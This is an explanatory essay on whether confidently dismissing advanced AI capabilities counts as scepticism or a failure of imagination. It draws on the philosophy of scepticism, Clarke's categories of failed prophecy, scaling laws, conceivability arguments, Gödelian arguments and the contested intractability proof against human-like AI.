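# Is dismissing advanced AI capability scepticism or a failure of imagination?

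## What dismissal, scepticism and failure of imagination mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing a program or reading an X-ray. Several of the companies that build the most capable systems expect them to match people across most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. Of the many people who doubt this, some find the evidence too thin to judge, some think AGI is improbable, and some say confidently that it will never come, or not for a very long time. Dismissal here means a confident statement that AI will not reach a given capability, ever or within a stated time. Capability means what a system can do when used well, regardless of how many people use it or what effects it has.

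People who dismiss AI tend to call themselves sceptics, and their opponents tend to accuse them of a failure of imagination. Both terms have fairly exact meanings in the literature they come from, and neither describes this dismissal as well as the people using it think.

### Four claims that run together

Take a definite task, say running a scientific project for several months without supervision. A doubter might mean any of these:

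- Today's AI systems cannot do it.
- The present approach, which is to train large neural networks on data, will never produce a system that can.
- No machine will ever do it.
- Machines may well do it, but it will change little for decades.

The claim about decades concerns adoption. The evidence for it comes from costs, laws and the habits of firms, and a person could hold it while expecting AGI next year. The other claims concern capability, and the stronger ones imply the weaker ones but not the reverse. If no machine can ever do the task, then no system built with the present approach can, and neither can today's systems. A single system that does the task would refute all the capability claims, but no number of failures by today's systems would prove the two "never" claims. Proving that the present approach will never do the task requires finding a fault in the approach itself, and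 proving that no machine ever will requires a limit that applies to every machine, presumably from mathematics or physics.

In ordinary argument, people mix up claims about capability and claims about adoption, sometimes within one paragraph. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) quotes the astronomer William H. Pickering, who a few years after the first aeroplanes flew called the idea of giant passenger machines crossing the Atlantic "wholly visionary". Pickering added that even if a machine got across with one or two people, only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. Building a large passenger aeroplane could refute his first claim, but refuting the second required affordable tickets. Speakers also switch from claims about capability to claims about adoption when events prove them wrong, as Simon Newcomb did over flying machines. This is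 reasonable if the speaker admits that the new claim is different and needs its own evidence.

### Suspending judgement, doubting and denying

"I'm sceptical" can express suspended judgement, a low probability (say 5%) or outright denial (say under 0.1%). Someone who gives each of a hundred predictions a 5% chance expects about five to come true, while someone who gives each under 0.1% expects that probably none will. The two should also respond differently to evidence. After seeing a demonstration that is 19 times more probable if a prediction is right than if it is wrong, a person who started at 5% should be at 50%, and a person who started at 0.1% should be at just under 2%.

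The word "sceptic" was originally associated with suspended judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), the Greek *skepsis* means investigation, and the philosophers of the period distinguished three responses to how things seem: assent, rejection and suspension. The fullest surviving account is by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He begins by dividing people who search for the truth into Dogmatists, who think they have found it, those who assert that nobody can find it, and Sceptics, who keep looking. Sextus put several heads of Plato's Academy in the second group. This may be unfair to them, and an older version of *Ancient Skepticism* suggests that he was plausibly trying to set his own school apart from a competitor.

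Under this scheme, a person who says that no machine will ever do research counts as a Dogmatist rather than a sceptic, because he thinks he has found the answer. A person who says that nobody can know what AI will do takes the position that Sextus attributed to the Academy.

Suspending judgement also requires considering the arguments on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) gives the example of Barack Obama, who has no belief about whether the article's author has a mother called Judith, but isn't a sceptic about it because he has never considered the question. Refuting one bad argument in favour of a claim isn't enough either. So a reader who sees through one company's staged demonstration and stops there has discredited only that video, and has not yet suspended judgement about what AI can do.

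### Who owes evidence

Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who helped to found an American committee for investigating paranormal claims, came to think that many of its natural allies were misusing the word "sceptic". In *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, Truzzi (1987) argues that anyone who makes a claim must give evidence for it, and that more extraordinary claims need stronger evidence. Critics who say only "you have not proved it" have no such burden of proof, because they have made no claim. The burden does fall on critics who say "it is false" or "your result came from a fault in the experiment". Truzzi used the term "pseudo-sceptics" for people who deny a claim but call their denial doubt and accept no burden of proof.

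Truzzi's examples come from experiments on telepathy and similar phenomena. If a subject had an opportunity to cheat, the experiment is much weaker evidence, but the opportunity does not show that he cheated. A critic who thinks he did should test that. Truzzi allowed an exception for subjects with a record of cheating.

The same thing happens with AI test scores. GPT-4, a system that produces text, scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and the obvious suspicion was that its training data had included the questions. That suspicion weakens the score as evidence, but it doesn't show that the system can't do the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company ran each exam a second time without the questions that the model had seen, and reported the lower of the two scores. A critic can fairly object that OpenAI was checking its own model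 and ask for an outside check, but needs a result to support the further claim that the skill is an illusion.

A good objection to Truzzi's scheme is that it seems to leave a critic only two positions, agnostic or claimant. Most people who doubt AGI hold neither. They have noticed that grand technological promises often fail, or they know of an obstacle nobody has overcome, and they put the chance of AGI at about 5%. They aren't denying that it could happen, but they aren't suspending judgement in Sextus's sense either, because his sceptic finds the two sides equally convincing and they don't. They may also have to act. When opponents of the ancient sceptics complained that nobody can live without beliefs, the sceptics replied that they went by what seemed plausible. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for AGI is in a similar position, and an estimate of 5% is more useful to it than no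 estimate.

The objection looks right, and Truzzi partly concedes it in his essay. He writes that science can establish what is "empirically unlikely but not what is empirically impossible", and he criticises both camps for refusing to think in probabilities. The burden of proof still applies, but it grows as an estimate approaches 0% or 100%. Somebody who says 5% needs a reason, such as a record of similar promises, and somebody who says under 0.1% needs a far better one. A person who says 99% has to justify that figure too. Truzzi gives no scale for "extraordinary", which matters here because each side in the AI dispute regards the other's claim as the extraordinary one.

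### Clarke's two failures

Most people who accuse AI sceptics of a "failure of imagination" reverse the meaning Clarke gave the phrase. Clarke sorted confident but mistaken claims of impossibility into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has "all the relevant facts" but "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion". In a failure of imagination, "all the available facts are appreciated and marshaled correctly", but "the really vital facts are still undiscovered", and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. Clarke calls this second failure "less blameworthy".

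A critic who dismisses AI without having looked at the research shows what Clarke calls a failure of nerve rather than a failure of imagination, if either applies. Clarke's wording strictly covers only forecasters who have the relevant facts, but his examples include people who could have had them. One is the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was faultless but his starting assumptions were absurd, and the Smithsonian Institution had years before published a paper by Robert Goddard that would have corrected them. "Ignorance" might be a plainer term than "failure of nerve" for not having read the available research.

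A failure of imagination, by contrast, can happen to someone who knows all the available science. Clarke attributes one to Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the atom than anyone. Clarke's main example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could learn the shapes, distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but "never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". Scientists later used the spectroscope to work out what stars are made of from their light. Clarke faults Comte for saying "never", not for failing to foresee the spectroscope, which nobody could have done.

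The two accusations therefore work very differently against a living opponent. Anyone who alleges a failure of nerve can name the neglected facts, which the opponent can check. Nobody can demonstrate a failure of imagination in advance, because the decisive facts are by definition missing, and until they turn up a mistaken denial looks just like a correct one. A critic can at most point out that the denial lacks an "unless". Undiscovered facts can also be obstacles. An enthusiast who cites all the known evidence for AGI without admitting that something unknown may stand in the way makes Comte's mistake in reverse. Clarke paid little attention to that mistake. He told his readers to follow "all technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion". But a collection of failed dismissals cannot show how many dismissals were sound.

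### How AI systems learn

Anyone who accuses somebody of ignoring the science has to be able to say what the science is. For the AI systems at issue, it begins with the neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The models trained for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

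Engineers measure the model's error, or loss, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is 4.6. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. For each batch of text, training software works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the average loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly that way. In a typical run, Kaplan and colleagues did this 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts of chemistry. The network acquires any it has because learning them lowered the loss.

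Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers, human raters or an automatic check (such as running a program's tests) score them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. On average, the extra stage made no difference to its performance on multiple-choice exam questions. This single result from 2023 doesn't generalise far. According to *Prescriptive Scaling*, training after the prediction stage can shift task scores substantially.

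*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also points out that those shifts can occur without any change in the computing power used in the prediction stage. This matters because the scaling laws, the best-known regularities in the field, describe that stage.

### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the budget well divided between model and data, the loss fell as a small power of compute, the total amount of calculation in training:

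$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C$ is compute and $C_c$ is a constant. Multiplying $C$ by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by a little over 3%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a separate estimate of the exponent, also roughly $-0.05$.

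Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. If the loss starts at 3, that raises the probability the model gives the right token from about 5% to about 7% (in the geometric average).

The curve cannot fall to zero, because no amount of training makes text perfectly predictable. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and the power law describes only the loss above that constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind. The curve's shape has no settled explanation, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason "remains unclear". A doubter can fairly say that an unexplained trend may break, but this one has passed a serious test. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used a curve fitted to much smaller runs to accurately predict the model's final loss.

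### Which skills, and when

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and a useful skill may affect very few of them. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions lie behind it. The way people score skills can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes about 3% of attempts. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a better measure can ease this problem, but that forecasting task scores remains hard even then.

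*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as the models got better at predicting text. Scores on one common-sense quiz followed a clear trend in one research group's setup but rose and fell in another's. The paper acknowledges that better methods may make some of these results more predictable, and other researchers have found simple curves for task accuracy in controlled settings. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems quite well, after leaving out the 15 hardest. But it said that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict", citing a group of tasks on which models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend on one of them, Hindsight Neglect.

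Lourie and colleagues draw on a finding that models trained on the same text have equal capabilities if they have equal loss, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. A forecaster may therefore know the loss of next year's model fairly precisely and still have to build the model to learn what it can do.

Predicting when a skill will appear takes further assumptions, because a scaling law relates loss to compute, not time. A forecaster also has to guess how fast spending on compute will grow, how much methods, including reinforcement learning, will improve, and at what loss the skill will appear, which the trend did not supply for most of those 46 tasks. Anyone who uses scaling laws to name a year for AGI, or to rule it out, is relying on guesses that the laws don't provide.

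## Whether being unable to imagine something is evidence against it

A person can dismiss AI without having heard of scaling laws. One common way is to say "I cannot see how a machine could do that, so no machine ever will." Philosophers call this an argument from incredulity. It relies on a premise that speakers usually leave out:

1. I cannot see how a machine could do X.
2. If a machine could do X, I would see how.
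3. So no machine will do X.

Treating a failure to imagine something as evidence against it assumes that the speaker can't think of a way to do it, and that they would have thought of one if it existed. The first premise is usually true. The second is a claim about the speaker, and it is reasonable for some speakers. If a structural engineer spends a month failing to find a way to hold up a roof without pillars, that is some evidence that the roof needs them. The client's failure to think of a way adds nothing to that evidence.

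### Descartes and the gears

René Descartes wrote in 1637 that someone might build a machine that spoke, and even one that cried out when touched, but that it "could never modify its phrases to reply to the sense of whatever was said". The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988), in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this view to the clockwork machines Descartes knew. Descartes could see that ten thousand tiny gears could not hold a conversation. A machine with a million gears turning millions of times a second was logically possible, but neither he nor his contemporaries could have taken the idea seriously.

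Dennett thinks philosophers still mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into what is necessarily so, and that their "sense of silliness" restricts what they consider as much as logic does. (He uses "failure of imagination" more loosely than Clarke did, for any inability to take a possibility seriously.) He describes a debate in 1978 in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Roger Schank's programs for understanding ordinary language. In Dennett's account, they began by calling the project a conceptual error, but by the end Chomsky's objection had become a matter of taste. He conceded that human understanding might really consist of hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices, as Schank believed, but said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting". Dennett sided with the AI researchers, so Chomsky might have described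 the debate differently.

Dennett was replying to an essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who feared that AI might never get far unless one master program lay behind intelligence, because otherwise intelligence would be an astronomical number of separate tricks. Putnam also doubted that researchers could ever write everything a well-informed person knows into a machine. He may have been right on both points, but engineers built today's language models by training networks on text, without finding a master program or writing the knowledge in by hand. Putnam discussed machine learning, though mainly as a source of unsolved problems.

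Dennett writes that philosophers traditionally use more analysis to tell a real proof of impossibility from a failure of imagination, while AI researchers say "Build it and see". He expected most doubts about particular systems to be proved right when those systems failed. But following his advice to build can't prove that something is impossible, because a later system might work where an earlier one failed. It also takes too long for people who have to plan now. They need to know how much weight to give the judgment of someone who has looked for a way to build such a system and found none.

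### What a failed search is worth

If machines could do exactly 100 of 200 tasks, then before anyone examines a given task, the probability that a machine could do it would be 50%.

Suppose machines could do 100 of 200 tasks, and an uninformed person tries to work out how a machine could do each one. They find a real method for 10 of the possible tasks and imagine a false one for 5 of the impossible tasks. Machines could do 90 of the remaining 185 tasks, or 49%, compared with 50% of all the tasks. The person's failure to think of a method therefore lowers the probability that a machine could do a task by about one percentage point.

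A knowledgeable person spots 80 of the 100 real routes and makes the same 5 mistakes, so they see no route for 20 possible tasks and 95 impossible ones. When they see no route for a task, the probability that it is possible is now 20 in 115, or about 17%.

In general, if $d$ is the chance of spotting a real route and $f$ is the chance of seeing a false one, then starting from 50%,

$$P(\text{possible} \mid \text{no route seen}) = \frac{1-d}{(1-d)+(1-f)}$$

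The numbers are made up, but any others with the same large gap in $d$ would give a similar result. Adding more uninformed people doesn't help much, because they tend to lack the same knowledge and so miss the same routes.

An expert's $d$ depends on the deadline. If a machine is to do a task within two years, most of the necessary methods probably exist already, and a good researcher might well have an 80% chance of recognising them. Over a century, the route may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and the same researcher's chance might be 10%. So when experts see no route, that can be strong evidence that machines won't do the task soon, but almost no evidence that they never will. Comte knew the astronomy of 1835 well, but the discovery that let astronomers work out what stars are made of came later.

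Neural networks probably lower the figure further. Unlike a bridge designer, who has to know how the bridge will stand up, someone training a language model doesn't have to know how it will do a task. People can therefore be following a route to a capability before anyone could describe that route.

### Generalising from the machines one has seen

The mathematician Alan Turing thought that uninformed incredulity had some evidence behind it, but that the evidence was poor. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) collects claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience or doing something really new. People seldom supported these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly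 different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compares this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The people Turing had in mind were right about the machines they had seen, but he traced many of those machines' limitations to small storage capacity, which engineers were rapidly increasing. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. Anyone who generalises from existing machines therefore has to ask what causes a limitation and whether that cause will last. Someone who gave up on the whole field after trying one free chatbot in 2023 has not asked this, and neither has someone who expects AGI after watching three good demonstrations.

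Turing also gives an example of doubt done well. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". In 1949, Douglas Hartree took from this only that the machines built or planned by then did not seem able to learn. He considered it an open and exciting question whether a later machine could. Turing agreed completely. He wrote that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe in a machine that could think for itself, and that she had no obligation to claim everything she could have.

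Turing was less patient with what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. Few people say this openly, but Turing thought it affected most people who considered the subject, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He may have been right about the motive, but a belief held for a bad reason can still be true. People whose savings or careers depend on AGI also have a motive to believe it is possible.

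### Transparent iron

Philosophers ask, more carefully, whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. Stephen Yablo thought conceivability was the best available guide to possibility. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes him as saying that philosophers have discovered no serious alternative, then suggests that he may be exaggerating and lists several alternatives.

On Yablo's account, as Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri present it in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, to conceive of something a person has to imagine a whole situation in which it is true, in enough detail, and not merely entertain the idea. Peter van Inwagen accepted this standard and argued that people rarely meet it. He gave the example of a thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. A person can easily picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for the discovery and holding up something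 that looks like glass. But van Inwagen argued that imagining transparent iron would take the level of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. He held that the imagined prize ceremony is neither a situation that contains transparent iron nor one that lacks it.

So neither the vague picture nor the inability to form a better one shows whether transparent iron is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out that van Inwagen's argument deals only with ways of learning that something is possible, so someone could still learn that it is impossible by other means, such as a proof. They also reject his argument, partly because it assumes that possible worlds exist, which they consider far from obvious. They use a different argument to reach a weaker conclusion, which they think still supports his advice about method.

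Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, makes a similar complaint about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but have no consciousness. He argues that philosophers who claim to conceive of one underestimate how much they have to imagine. In his view, they picture something cruder, such as a creature that pulls its hand off a hot stove but isn't upset afterwards by the memory. That creature doesn't behave as people do. He admits he can't prove that every defender of zombies makes this mistake.

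All this concerns possibility in a very broad sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2021) distinguishes several narrower kinds. The claim that no material object can move faster than light is about physical possibility. The claim that nobody can travel from Rome to New York in under three hours is about technological possibility, and engineers could make it false without any change in physics. Predictions about AI are mostly about technological possibility. Even a perfectly detailed conception of AGI would show at most that the idea makes sense, which few people who dismiss AGI deny. It wouldn't show that anyone could build AGI with the chips, data and methods they are likely to have.

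### "It only predicts the next word"

Turing noticed that explaining how a machine could do something rarely persuades anyone. The method must be mechanical, and listeners find it "really rather base". Today people usually describe that method by saying that a language model only predicts the next word.

This is correct as a description of the first stage of training, apart from the "only". As a reason for dismissal, it is what Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some mental capacity simply because its workings can be described in plainer terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. One could equally argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a set of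 neurons firing. Such an argument is valid only if the critic adds evidence that a system of that description cannot do the task.

Predicting the next word can be hard. The next word after "17 × 23 =" is 391, and a model that gets such products right for pairs of numbers that never appeared together in its training data must have some method of working them out. Calling a model a next-word predictor describes how it outputs an answer, one token at a time, but explains very little about how it computes that answer.

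Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why critics describe a language model as just predicting the next word. The model also does nothing but arithmetic on long lists of numbers, yet nobody calls it "just a number cruncher", because its developers trained it to predict words. They later trained it to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it does more than predict. The paper compares the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it as one. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer in the paper's view, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned it for that.

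This seems a reasonable way to decide what to call a language model, but it has little bearing on capability. WD-40 lubricates well whatever its makers intended, and a working program still works if the model that wrote it was "just" predicting tokens. In a more relevant example from the paper, one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the first is good at baseball questions and bad at baking ones. Nor does it help predict what next year's model will fail at, since it was equally true of the weakest and strongest language models.

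Some critics do offer the missing evidence. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the internal structure that people use to recombine familiar parts into new thoughts. Researchers later tested this with sets of tasks such as SCAN, which requires a network to turn commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations and lengths it did not meet in training. According to Millière and Buckner, early networks did much worse on the new material, but many later ones scored anywhere from good to perfect, often after changes to their design or training data. Critics of neural networks already had a second argument, that any network that succeeds must be carrying out the kind of symbolic rules they had favoured all along. That might matter a great deal to psychologists, but it can't support a dismissal, because anyone who argues this accepts that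 the network can do the task.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) is another critique that goes beyond description. It separates two processes that critics often treat as one. In training, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. The paper reports a failure that it attributes to the training method rather than to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. This is a real objection to one way of training, and researchers have responded by trying others. Theorems about what transformers can compute may offer a broader objection.

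### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues gave the best defence of the deflating descriptions in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). As Grzankowski and colleagues summarise the idea, a language model, like a parrot that says "Polly wants a cracker", produces words that people can interpret but doesn't know what they mean.

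The argument is strongest when it starts from the training data. Text consists of form, meaning words in a certain order, and does not include the things the words refer to. Someone shut in a library of books in a language they had never learned, with no pictures or dictionary, might eventually work out which words follow which, and even write passable sentences, without ever finding out which word means salt. This avoids the redescription fallacy because it gives a reason why the process should fall short, which is that the books don't contain the information.

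Whether this is a good reason depends on what meaning is. Some linguists and philosophers hold that a word's meaning can be recovered from how people use it alongside other words, a view known as distributional semantics. If they are right, the library does contain a good deal of meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues expect much of the dispute to depend on whether this view is correct, and they see no reason in principle why a system that predicts words couldn't also grasp what they mean.

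Even if Bender and colleagues are right, their argument applies to fewer capability claims than people tend to assume. It applies directly to the claim that a model understands what it writes. It also gives some reason to expect a model trained only on text to fail at tasks that depend on facts nobody has written down. But it gives no reason to expect failure at writing formal proofs or programs that pass tests, because a computer checks these by form alone. It also does not fully apply to models that train on images as well as text, or on whether their programs passed the tests, since those models receive information from outside the text.

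A defender of Descartes could therefore say that today's chatbots respond to the form of what people say and not to its sense. That may be true, but Descartes was wrong to expect that a machine's replies would not fit the conversation. Anyone who argues that chatbots will never do scientific research because they are "parrots" must also assume that research requires a kind of understanding they can't have. Giving them research to do would test that assumption.

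### Being able to imagine it is no better

Sceptics can use much of this argument against believers. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) describes AGI conferences where believers made him feel that his doubts came from a limited imagination or from not knowing the latest work. He answers that the evidence for AGI is "flimsy" and that speculation is limited only by imagination.

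He is right about the accusation. People can say "You lack imagination" just as easily to someone who doubts telepathy or perpetual motion, and they can say it without producing evidence. The arithmetic for failed searches also applies to successful ones. When the knowledgeable person in the example sees a route, the probability rises from 50% to 94%, because that person sees 80 real routes for every 5 false ones. An enthusiast who sees a route to 80 of the possible tasks and also to 80 of the impossible ones leaves the probability at 50%. Experiments have shown that picturing an event tends to make people judge it more probable, so the enthusiast may feel surer without having learned anything. Someone who pictures the headline "AI cures cancer" has imagined about as much as the audience at the Nobel ceremony in van Inwagen's example.

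Salvaggio's own reasons are weaker. He makes art from AI glitches, and says he finds the machine fragile and "hopelessly stupid". His experience is first-hand, but it is limited to the systems he had used by October 2025, and Turing's question about what causes the limitation still applies. He also says belief in AGI rests on faith in scaling laws, which is a fair criticism of anyone who uses them to predict the year AGI will arrive.

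A believer in advanced AI doesn't need to picture how the finished system will work, because a trend or a successful test is evidence even when nobody understands the mechanism. A believer who has only a conjecture can reasonably say so. Turing believed that by about 2000 computers would often pass for people in a five-minute conversation, and he saw no harm in publishing such conjectures as long as he clearly distinguished them from proved facts.

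## Mathematical and physical limits as grounds for dismissal

Dismissing a capability is not a failure of imagination if there is a proof that the capability is impossible. Alan Turing in effect proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar proof that no program can do scientific research would end the dispute about AGI, and several people believe they have one.

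Proofs of such limits are about mathematical objects such as functions and strings of digits. Applying them to a real task requires a further step, which is rarely proved. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) translated well-known arguments against language models into the terms of computing theory. Some critics mean that no program could do the task, some that every program would take impossibly long, and a surprising number that no system could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy found that even the arguments he could state precisely were far from proved, usually because nobody knows enough about human thought to define the task.

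### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, all exact enough for a computer to apply. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it can't prove G, so G is true.

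The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. He reasoned that a machine that does mathematics is a formal system, so there is a G that it cannot prove. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this G is true, so, he argued, we are not that machine or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain relies on some physical process that no computer can reproduce. Guerzhoy points out that Penrose can still allow that thinking is some kind of computation, provided it goes beyond the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

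Lucas's critics accept Gödel's theorem but dispute his claim that "we can see" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. A mathematician may be fairly sure of this for a short list of axioms, but hardly for a machine with billions of parameters. Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. Turing had objected in 1950 that people asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. C. H. Whiteley later illustrated such a limit with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

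Lucas's argument also assumes a machine that never contradicts itself. Mathematicians and language models both make mistakes, so it isn't clear that Gödel's theorem applies to either. Even if Lucas were right, a machine could fail to prove its own Gödel sentence and still do all the mathematics anyone has ever needed.

### A proof that nobody can train a human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious attempt in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that obtaining human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to finish it. For example, if each extra binary digit in the input doubles the work, an input of 100 digits takes about $10^{30}$ steps, or about 40,000 years for a computer that does a billion billion steps a second.

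They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw perfect, unbiased samples of situations and of what people do in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition in a randomly drawn situation:

$$P(A \text{ does something a person might do}) \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

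Describing the situation takes up to $n$ binary digits. If $m$ behaviours are possible and a person might show $h$ of them in that situation, a random choice would be human-like with probability $h/m$. It is enough for $A$ to beat that probability by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, though not too fast. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a source of examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists accept.

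Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. You could feed it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour. You would run the method several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, you would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

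Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are at best "decoys".

The proof goes wrong when it substitutes labelled strings for human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on what people do, whereas the proof requires it to work on any data that an efficient program could generate. Some of that data might come from a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern, and a method could fail on it yet still learn human behaviour very well. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns from *every* such source, and computer scientists have known roughly that since 1984.

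Guerzhoy also applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in place of human behaviour. Every step still holds, because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. The proof would therefore rule out learning to classify ImageNet, which a neural network did in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair their proof by arguing that human behaviour contains parts as hard to learn as the cryptographic data, since people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include what people write down along the way, and that the problem may stop being a natural one if the data leave it out. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive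 bias, a learning method's built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern. The 2012 network did well partly because its design suited images, and some design may suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a design exists, and he says he hasn't proved the opposite of the theorem.

His objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. The journal that published the proof also published his reply, in 2026. Van Rooij has meanwhile strengthened the conclusion. The 2024 paper's claim was about the next few decades, but in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, from 2026, she says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

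Language models predict what a person wrote next far better than chance, and tend to do it better when they have more of the preceding text. This is not what one would expect if the theorem described the data that people actually produce, although no finite test can strictly refute the theorem, because it is about what happens as situations grow without limit.

A repaired proof would still apply to machines that behave like people. A program that designed drugs by methods no chemist would use might fail Dr. Ingenia's test despite having the capability. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say no one has shown AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on that point.

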